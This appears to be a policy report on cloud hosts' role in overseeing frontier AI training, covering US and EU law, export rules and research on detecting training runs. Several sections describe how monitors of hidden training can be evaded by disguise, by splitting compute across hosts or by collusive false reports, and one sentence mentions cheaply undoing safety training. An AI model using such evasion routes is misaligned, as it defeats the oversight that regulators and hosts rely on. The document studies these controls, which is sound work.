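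None of these disclosed terms gives a host the right to test a model during training or to pause a run. However, Microsoft and OpenAI have agreed at least once to let outsiders judge what a model can do. In October 2025, they announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The panel's verdict would have affected the companies' commercial rights, not whether OpenAI could continue training, and they have since amended their agreement.

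## What the law asks of developers and of their hosts

The main laws on frontier AI apply to whoever develops a model, and renting out computers doesn't make a company a developer under any of them. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to manage severe risks and report serious incidents. As a result, much of what OpenAI and Anthropic promised at Seoul is becoming compulsory. None of these laws requires Microsoft, Amazon or Google to check what their customers train.

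American officials and legislators have tried several times to give hosts their own duties. The two broadest attempts, a 2023 executive order and a 2024 California bill, failed. Export law has gone further. Since November 19, 2026, supplying a Chinese company with a large amount of computing from a data center abroad can require a US license, but the rule doesn't require any test of the company's model.

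### Who counts as a developer in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The act covers a lab once it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, even if it never finishes the run.

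A host probably does not count as having trained the model, even though its machines perform the operations. The definition depends on how much computing power the person "has used, or intends to use" for training. The lab decides how much to use and for what model, while the host only sells it the power.

The act's main duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. This total includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry almost no votes, so neither company appears to be an affiliate. If either were, its revenue would count toward Anthropic's total, but the duties would still fall on Anthropic.

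A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model it deploys. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The act defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

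The duty to follow a published framework makes promises that used to be voluntary legally enforceable. If Microsoft promises to pause development of a dangerous model and then doesn't, California's attorney general can seek a fine. This may also make a cloud company more reluctant to extend its framework to customers. The act is about a developer's own models, so it's unclear whether the state could enforce an extra promise about somebody else's, but the company's lawyers would probably want to avoid the risk.

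A well-funded lab with little revenue has much lighter duties. It must publish a short report when it deploys a frontier model and must report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. If it keeps the model for internal use, the state may not learn about the model until there is an incident to report. Safe Superintelligence, which rents Google's chips and didn't sign the Seoul commitments, could be in this position if it trained a model above the threshold before it had much revenue. Google would have no duty to tell the state about the training run, though it could voluntarily report an incident through the channel the act provides for members of the public.

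New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators first passed a version that defined large developers by how much they spent on computing, then amended it in early 2026 to follow California's definitions closely. Hosts therefore have much the same legal position in both states.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier AI Act | RAISE Act | AI Act |
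| Start of the duties | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP for the strictest duties |
| Revenue test | Over $500 million for the main duties | Over $500 million for the main duties | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm |
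| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Duty to review a customer's training | None | None | None |

### Providers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the word "provider" where the American laws use "developer". The provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under its own name or trademark. A company that only rents out a cluster does neither. In a similar example from the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to an online repository hosted by another company is the provider.

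The words about having someone else develop a model could still bind a cloud company. If Amazon commissioned a new general-purpose model from OpenAI and sold it in Europe under Amazon's name, Amazon would be the provider, even though OpenAI trained the model. Amazon's own framework is unclear about such cases. But if OpenAI only adapted one of its existing models for Amazon, OpenAI would probably remain the provider.

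All providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must test such a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

The duty to protect infrastructure affects hosts indirectly. Anthropic has to make sure that the buildings where it keeps Claude's weights are secure, but some of them belong to Amazon and Google, so it presumably gets the assurances it needs through its contracts. For high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the act requires companies that supply tools or services to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access it needs to comply. The act has no similar rule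 for companies that host the training of general-purpose models.

The Commission can learn about a large training run before it ends. A provider must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and the guidelines expect providers to estimate the total before a large pretraining run begins. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. These duties and powers all concern the provider. Nobody has to ask the host to check the provider's compute estimate, although the host could probably give a useful second figure.

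Most large developers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is one voluntary way to comply with the act. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Signatories agree to evaluate their models throughout development, and to continue only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. This is close to what the companies promised at Seoul, and both commitments cover each signatory's own models.

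### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

A company that modifies another developer's model can become the provider of the modified model. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for the compute used in the modification at a third of the original model's training compute, the same fraction Microsoft uses in its framework. If the original model's training compute is unknown, the guidelines use the same default as Microsoft for a model with systemic risk, but only a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

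Suppose a startup rents chips from Microsoft and further trains an open-weight model that originally took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the startup uses more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, it becomes the provider of the modified model and must document what it changed. Microsoft doesn't become a provider, because it didn't modify the model.

A rule based on compute is fairly easy to apply, but it can miss dangerous changes. Safety training usually takes a small part of a model's total training compute, and undoing it can take far less. A customer could therefore turn a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents into one that explains them, using well under a third of that total. Neither the customer nor its host would then have new duties under the guidelines.

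### The 2023 executive order and the Commerce Department's proposal

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 was the first serious American attempt to involve hosts. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its location and total power to the government. The rule covered clusters in a single data center, connected by fast network links, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach that level.

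Developers had to report separately on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including their training plans, security, and safety test results. The government would have learned about the machines from the host and about the model from the developer, without the host having to know how the two were connected.

A third provision required the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department published its proposal in January 2024 and took comments until April 29. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have needed programs to identify their customers. The department could also have restricted particular foreign customers' access to American cloud services.

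The proposal would have required a cloud company to report a foreign customer's large training run within 15 days of learning about it. The report would have included an estimate of the number of operations and the expected start and finish dates, but little about what the model could do. A run on 100,000 chips could have ended before the report arrived. The proposal did not cover American customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

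The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule by January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order. The revocation removed the basis for reports on AI training. But the idea of checking foreign cloud customers came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, so an administration could pursue those checks without a new law.

### The cluster rules in California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It used the same definition of a large cluster, except that the machines didn't have to be in one data center. When a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the cluster's operator would have had to:

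- obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- check this information again before each later use on that scale
- record the internet addresses and times at which the customer used the cluster
- keep records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request
- be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the customer's training and running of models

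A model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

These provisions would have given a host some of what it needs to supervise a customer's training by requiring it to ask about the run and be able to stop it. But the bill set no rule for when an operator should use the shutdown, so a host that disagreed with the lab about a half-trained model would have had no guidance. Nor did the bill require the operator to test the model or judge the developer's tests. The developer would have had separate duties to write a safety protocol and be able to shut down its own model.

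The fines for cluster operators were up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones, and $10 million in total for related violations. Those are small sums for Microsoft or Amazon, and they might have mattered less to either company than the embarrassment of having broken the law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether the models were used in risky settings. He didn't single out the rules for cluster operators. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has a size threshold but no duties for hosts. So California has rejected the cluster rules only as part of a larger bill, and current law doesn't prevent the legislature from reviving them.

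### Export rules before November 2026

For years, American export law controlled who could receive a chip but not who could use it over the internet. A seller needed a license to ship an advanced chip to Shanghai, but a company in Shanghai could rent the same chip in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. It confirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

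The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) was the first export rule to deal directly with cloud customers' training. It restricted chip exports worldwide and required licenses to export the weights of certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had made the weights public. It also added a "red flag" (a warning sign) to the bureau's guidance for exporters.

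The warning was for a cloud company helping to train one of these models for a customer based outside the United States and 18 allied countries. Since weights are easy to copy, the customer might send them to a country for which a license was required, and the cloud company might then have "aided and abetted" a violation. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, it should apply for any required license or tell the customer to do so.

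To receive chips under one exemption, companies in the allied countries had to sign a statement promising not to rent the chips to customers from outside the group for training such models, unless the US government agreed. This requirement was fairly light, since each company had to sign only once and the statement went to the government only for very large purchases.

Both measures were about customers' training runs, which is unusual among the rules for hosts. But they barely had time to operate. Exporters had to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule.

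On the same day, the office issued a narrower warning that exporters might need a license to supply chips to a cloud company if they knew the company would train AI for a Chinese customer's use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Because this warning depended on the model's intended use, a host with no reason to suspect such a purpose would have had little to do.

The AI Diffusion Rule then stayed in the regulations for 18 months. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). That decision therefore couldn't formally take effect until Congress had received it. The finding couldn't force anyone to enforce the old rule, but it added to exporters'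 confusion.

Meanwhile the government was starting to add customer checks to other export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider certain chip sales to China case by case. One condition is that the recipient use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorized remote access. A Chinese data center that bought the chips would thus have to check its own customers to comply with American export rules.

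Congress considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act. It would extend the government's export powers to the use of controlled chips over a network, so officials could regulate cloud access without relying on a shipment of chips. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The Commerce Department's November rule uses existing powers to reach many of the same customers by regulating the chips that cloud companies use.

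### Who needs a license under the November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It covers data centers that provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements". The rule isn't limited to systems that are smarter than people, because "super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.

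The company that needs the license depends on when the Chinese customer arrives:

| Situation | Who needs a license |
|---|---|
| A seller ships chips abroad knowing that the data center will serve such a customer above the threshold | The seller |
| A data center abroad already has the chips and later starts serving such a customer above the threshold | The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer |
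| A data center was already serving such a customer when the rule came out | The data center, within 90 days, if it wants to continue |

The 90 days end on February 17, 2027. A data center that continues without a license would "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to new chips. For a cloud company, that threat is probably more serious than a fine.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all have data centers abroad, and the rule contains no general exemption for American hosts. A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. But *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports. The rule controls exports and transfers abroad, so both parts probably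 exclude chips that have never left the United States. A Chinese company that rented a cluster in Virginia might therefore not trigger it.

### How much computing is "significant"

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s.

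That cluster is small for frontier training. At 16-bit precision, it could perform at most 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Running at full speed, it would take about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than four years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The clusters covered by Biden's order and SB 1047 were at least 130 times as powerful. A host that can tell when a Chinese customer passes 760 chips should easily notice when any customer rents 100,000.

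The computing can be in one data center or spread across several "linked" ones, which share resources and work together as one. Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company rents 500 H100s in Malaysia and 400 in Thailand from the same host. Neither group reaches the threshold of 12 million TPP alone, but together they come to about 14.2 million. The host would need a license if the two sites were linked, but apparently not if they were separate. Morrison Foerster suggests that hosts consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest. This may simplify compliance, but a host could also do it to stay under the threshold.

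It's less clear how to count several Chinese customers who each rent a little computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. A cautious host would add the customers' computing together. The bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the numbers could change. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be among the main issues.

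### What a host has to find out

The rule requires data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns or controls them directly or indirectly. The host has to look beyond the address on the contract, since the customer may be a subsidiary or may be renting computing for someone else. The host also has to track how much computing each customer uses, and to check customers again after they sign up, because a license may become necessary after the chips arrive.

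A seller or host needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, but export law defines that word broadly to include awareness that the use is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. Ordinary cloud contracts create a different incentive, because under them a host may feel legally safer if it knows little about a customer's work.

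The host may also have to ask what the customer is doing, because the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on social media. The government considers these systems less dangerous. If a Chinese retailer says it uses its 2,000 chips to recommend products, the host needs some reason to believe it. The host can check this by identifying the kind of software, without measuring what a model can do.

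### Why a license is no substitute for a safety review

If Microsoft rented 100,000 chips in Malaysia to an American lab and another 100,000 to a Chinese company, the export rule would require a license only for the Chinese company. This would be true even if the American lab's half-trained model turned out to help novices work toward a biological weapon and the Chinese company were training a harmless translation model. Microsoft might no longer need the license if the Chinese company moved its headquarters to London and came under a British parent company, though the model would be the same.

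The difference follows from the purpose of export law, which is to keep certain countries from gaining military and intelligence advantages. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentions some of the same dangers as safety frameworks, such as AI that helps its user develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. But it controls them according to where the customer is based and how much computing the customer uses. A host can check both before training starts, whereas a safety review needs a model to test.

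If a cloud company has to identify the owners of its large customers, measure their computing across several sites and notice when it grows, it already has much of the information it would need to find frontier training runs. Extending these checks to American and European customers would be mostly a matter of policy. The export rule is much less helpful for assessing the models, because it contains no capability thresholds, tests or procedure for judging a developer's own results.

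A bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would be much more drastic. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. The magazine Reason reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. These prohibitions would most obviously bind the labs. They would bind a host directly only if they also covered companies that supply computing for a forbidden system. Otherwise the host would mainly lose business, because its customers could no longer lawfully use its clusters for frontier training.

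## How a host could tell that a customer is training a frontier model

A host can't review a training run it doesn't know about, so a commitment that covered customers' training would have to start with detection. The host's billing records already show which customers have rented enough computing to train a frontier model. By measuring power use and network traffic, it could probably also tell whether a customer was training a model or running a finished one, but neither the records nor the measurements would show what the model can do.

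A host already knows that OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models, so it would mainly need to learn when a run starts and how large it is. Detection matters more for customers the host doesn't know well, such as a new lab or a company that rents through a subsidiary.

### What a host already knows

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what cloud companies record about their customers, partly by interviewing six of them. They also considered how easily a customer could falsify each kind of information:

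| Information | Examples | Does the host have it? | Could the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it, with false details |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some hosts collect it | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
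| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | – |

Billing records are the hardest evidence for a customer to falsify, because the host owns the machines and assigns them itself. The host also knows how the machines are connected. If a customer rents ten groups of 10,000 chips with only slow links between the groups, the customer will have trouble using them all for one large training run. The same 100,000 chips on a single fast network would be very well suited to frontier training.

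The last row covers what the host normally can't see, because cloud companies design their services to keep themselves from inspecting a customer's code, data, model weights or safety test results.

### Estimating the training compute

A host can estimate the size of a run with one multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × fraction of peak achieved × time

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips in a large cluster run below their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If they average 40% of it, 32,000 chips perform 1.28 × 10^19 operations a second and take about 90 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 chips take about 29 days.

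Newer chips shorten these times. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, has a peak speed of roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at the same precision. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 B200s would need about 13 days.

| Cluster | Days to 10^26 FLOP at 30% of peak | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 H100s | 121 | 90 | 72 |
| 100,000 H100s | 39 | 29 | 23 |
| 32,000 B200s | 54 | 40 | 32 |
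| 100,000 B200s | 17 | 13 | 10 |

The host knows the number of chips, their peak speed and the rental period, but it usually has to guess utilization, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. An error in that guess causes a proportional error in the host's estimate of training compute. If the host assumes 40% and the lab achieves 30%, the host will estimate 10^26 FLOP when the lab has performed only 7.5 × 10^25. That hardly matters for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but it could lead the host to misjudge whether a smaller run crosses a legal threshold.

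A host could also misjudge the precision of a customer's calculations. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so assuming the wrong format could put the host's estimate off by a factor of two. The estimate also depends on the peak speed assumed for the chip. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations, at 34% utilization. With a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, those chips would perform nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time. Heim and colleagues seem to have assumed a slower peak speed, perhaps that of a different version of the chip.

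The formula is more reliable for ruling customers out. No cluster can exceed its peak speed, so a 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP takes at least 1.16 million chip-days on H100s. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 100 days uses only a million chip-days, so it can't have reached the threshold at that precision. A cloud company can do this calculation from the bill alone, and it would probably rule out almost all of its customers.

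For the few that remain, the host could measure utilization instead of guessing it. Heim and colleagues suggest counting the instructions the chips execute or measuring the data moving through their memory and between machines. Power use is a cruder guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

### Why a large total doesn't settle the matter

An estimate that a customer used 10^26 FLOP doesn't show what the compute was for. A company that ran a popular chatbot on 100,000 chips for a month could use as much without training anything. A lab could also divide that compute among several smaller models, none of which would reach the threshold. The estimate is almost useless for detecting frontier training by the largest customers, because a million H100-class chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

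A small total isn't always reassuring either. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. After pretraining, they were about equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A host that looked only for enormous pretraining runs could miss a later stage that uses less computing but makes the model much more capable. Reinforcement learning may also be harder to recognize, because the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, which is the same kind of work as answering users.

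A customer such as Anthropic could also spread the compute for a single model over several hosts. If three hosts each supplied a third of a run of 10^26 FLOP, each would see about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and might conclude the customer was well below the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that hosts record the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer that uses 100,000 chips for ten days has a frontier-sized cluster, even if it hasn't finished a frontier-sized run there.

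### Asking customers what they will train

The host could ask the customer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require this kind of check, an idea borrowed from banking. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers that use very large amounts of computing, keep records, look for signs of fraud, and report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government.

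The scheme would apply above a threshold of total operations. Egan and Heim chose this measure because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can convert the hours into operations. They wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly as training methods improved. They also raised the possibility of covering the computers that technology companies use for their own models, so that a host couldn't avoid the rules by training in-house.

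Microsoft had already proposed much the same thing. Egan and Heim credit the company and its president, Brad Smith, with calling in 2023 for know-your-customer techniques in AI development. Microsoft also proposed that year that governments license the data centers used for the most capable models. Yet its standard terms still don't require customers to say what they will train on a reserved cluster, although Microsoft could add that requirement without a new law. Export law now requires some checks on large Chinese customers, but those cover ownership and the amount of computing.

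Heim and colleagues proposed a broader role for cloud companies, which would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers told them, and enforce rules by limiting access to computing. The proposal was mainly meant to help governments enforce regulation, but Heim and colleagues noted that a cloud company could also write safety rules into its own terms of service.

For detection, they suggested that a host first list the clusters it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It would then measure known jobs on those clusters to learn what training looks like. When a customer asked for one of the clusters, the host would verify the customer's identity, ask what work it planned to run, and compare the answer with measurements once the work began. The host would follow up where the measurements were unclear.

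A declaration would be useful even if the host could check it only roughly. If AWS's standard terms required customers to declare large training runs, a false declaration would be a breach, and AWS would have a reason to investigate without first having to show that the model was dangerous. The host would also learn things from an honest declaration that it can't measure, such as how much of the run had already taken place elsewhere.

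Hosts could catch some false declarations by comparing records. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google compete for the same customers, so an agreement to exchange details of those customers' computing could raise competition concerns. Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on what antitrust law allows. The hosts might share only the rate and total of computing for customers above a threshold, or send the figures to a government office to add up.

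A host may also prefer not to discover that a customer is training a frontier model. Heim and colleagues warn that when a cloud company and an AI developer are close partners, both benefit from rapid progress and have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend extra outside scrutiny in such cases, which would include Amazon's and Google's relationships with Anthropic.

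### Recognizing training from the outside

To check a declaration, a host has to tell training from other work without reading the customer's code. It can do this because the two put different demands on a chip. When a model answers a question, data passes through it in one direction. In training, the program also works backward through the model to find how each weight contributed to the error, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Thousands of chips repeat these steps together, so their power use tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm.

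Cloud companies have noticed, for practical reasons, that training draws power differently from answering users. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes an earlier study of language models in cloud data centers. During training, simultaneous peaks in power use left only about 3% of the power capacity unused, compared with about 21% when the models were answering users. Heim and colleagues expected other signs of training, including tens of thousands of chips that stay almost constantly busy and exchange little data with the outside world.

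In 2024 the evidence for automatic detection was still thin. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that could distinguish different kinds of AI work with about 95% accuracy, but researchers had mostly tested them on jobs they ran themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if the host had to report its findings to a regulator.

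Three studies from 2026 have since tested whether a monitor can recognize training, including when somebody tries to hide it:

| Study | What it measured | Main result | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings built into Nvidia chips, once a second | 98.2% accuracy at separating training from other work | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at a time |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Electric current, in five-second recordings | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and non-AI work | Individual chips |
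| Kimpson | Electric current, over 23.4 hours in all | Flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained hidden training | One H200 chip |

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier intended partly for cloud companies. It detects training from nine readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, that Nvidia's chips provide without slowing the customer's work or revealing its code, data or weights. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that weren't training, or about 31 in every thousand. A host could manage that many false alarms if it checked only customers with enough chips for a frontier run.

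The classifier did worse against disguises it hadn't seen before. It still detected at least 99.6% of training that used several chips at once, but its accuracy fell to 43% in the hardest case. Frontier training always uses many chips, so the 99.6% figure is probably more relevant, although eight chips are far fewer than 100,000. Rahman and Tajdari also cite an argument that hosts could detect a run spread over several clouds, but that argument works only if each host can reliably recognize training on its own machines.

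In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured electrical current with a probe outside the chip, so they didn't have to trust any software on the machine. They recorded seventeen language models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. The clearest sign of training came when the program updated the weights.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that is especially well suited to checking customer declarations. The monitor learned what the declared work looked like, such as a chip answering users or sitting idle, and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. When training took place in short bursts during declared work, the monitor caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds.

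A host could use this method if a lab said that a cluster was only for running finished models. But it depends on good recordings of the declared work. When the recordings left out a legitimate activity, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which made the mistake obvious. If training was included by mistake, the monitor could miss later training without any sign that something was wrong. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips monitored separately would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a host would have to combine readings from many chips. The test also used a model with only 168 million weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's.

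Measuring a whole building's power would be simpler than attaching a probe to every chip, but probably less reliable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a facility in which training adds a regular rhythm to the power use. Equipment between the chips and the meter can suppress that rhythm. A host has an advantage over an outside inspector because it owns the building and can measure closer to the chips.

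All of these methods test whether a chip is training something. They don't identify the model, and they can't distinguish a safe frontier model from a dangerous one. If a lab openly trains on its cluster, they would add little to the compute estimate except a better idea of when training starts and stops.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Cloud companies have spent years making it harder for their own staff to see what customers are doing, as Amazon has with its Nitro system. Confidential computing, which Nvidia's H100 supports, goes further. It creates a protected area on the chip, called a trusted execution environment, where the customer's code and data stay hidden from the host even while in use.

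These protections help safety as well as privacy. A dishonest cloud employee who could read a lab's checkpoints could also steal them, and every safety framework treats the theft of a dangerous model's weights as a serious risk. If Amazon weakened Nitro to inspect its customers' models, it might make a catastrophe more likely. But the same protections prevent Amazon from finding out that a customer's partly trained model can help with a biological weapon.

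Nitro and encryption would hinder detection less than they would hinder a full review, because the host can still see how many chips it bills for and how much electricity they use. The chips' internal readings may be harder to rely on. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant doesn't control the underlying system that reports these readings, but a frontier lab that rents whole machines may have more control. The host would then need a separate, protected way to collect them.

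Customers may object even to measurements that don't involve reading their files. Rahman and Tajdari mention earlier work in which researchers recovered the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. A lab could reasonably worry that detailed power recordings would reveal its methods to a host that also builds models. Less detailed readings would reduce that risk, and a host looking for training runs that last weeks doesn't need thousands of measurements a second.

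Attestation could ease the conflict. An attestation is a customer's formal statement that it has met a requirement, and with confidential computing the chip can help prove it. The customer would run an agreed program inside the chip's protected area. The chip would sign a record of the program and its result, and the host would check the signature without seeing the weights or the data. Heim and colleagues suggest that a lab could use this method to prove that it had run a particular safety test and got a particular result.

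In 2024 nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and researchers had studied attestation of training less than attestation of tests on finished models. An attestation also covers only what happened inside the protected area, though the host could partly make up for this with its own records. If a lab proved that a run had used 6 × 10^25 FLOP but had rented enough computing for 2 × 10^26, the host could ask what the lab had done with the rest.

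### Compute or perplexity?

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure closer to what a model has learned. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Under the proposal, labs would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass them until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also asked labs to agree on limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

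To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model text it hasn't seen and records the probability the model assigned to each piece that came next. The model's loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1, the minimum. OpenAI's published figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models, so they must be losses rather than perplexities.

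Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. If a lab finds a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, the compute total halves, but the model is just as dangerous and its perplexity stays the same. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute alone for this reason.

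But perplexity describes only the pretrained model. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress came from training after pretraining. A limit based on perplexity alone would hardly have reflected that progress. A compute total at least includes the operations used for reinforcement learning, even if it is a poor measure of their effect. Perplexity scores from different labs are also hard to compare, since labs split text into pieces differently and train on different data.

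Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where it published its own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. According to Lorica's summary of the reply, one problem is that labs would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which carries its own risk of misalignment. Labs held at a limit could also use the time to find better ways to train.

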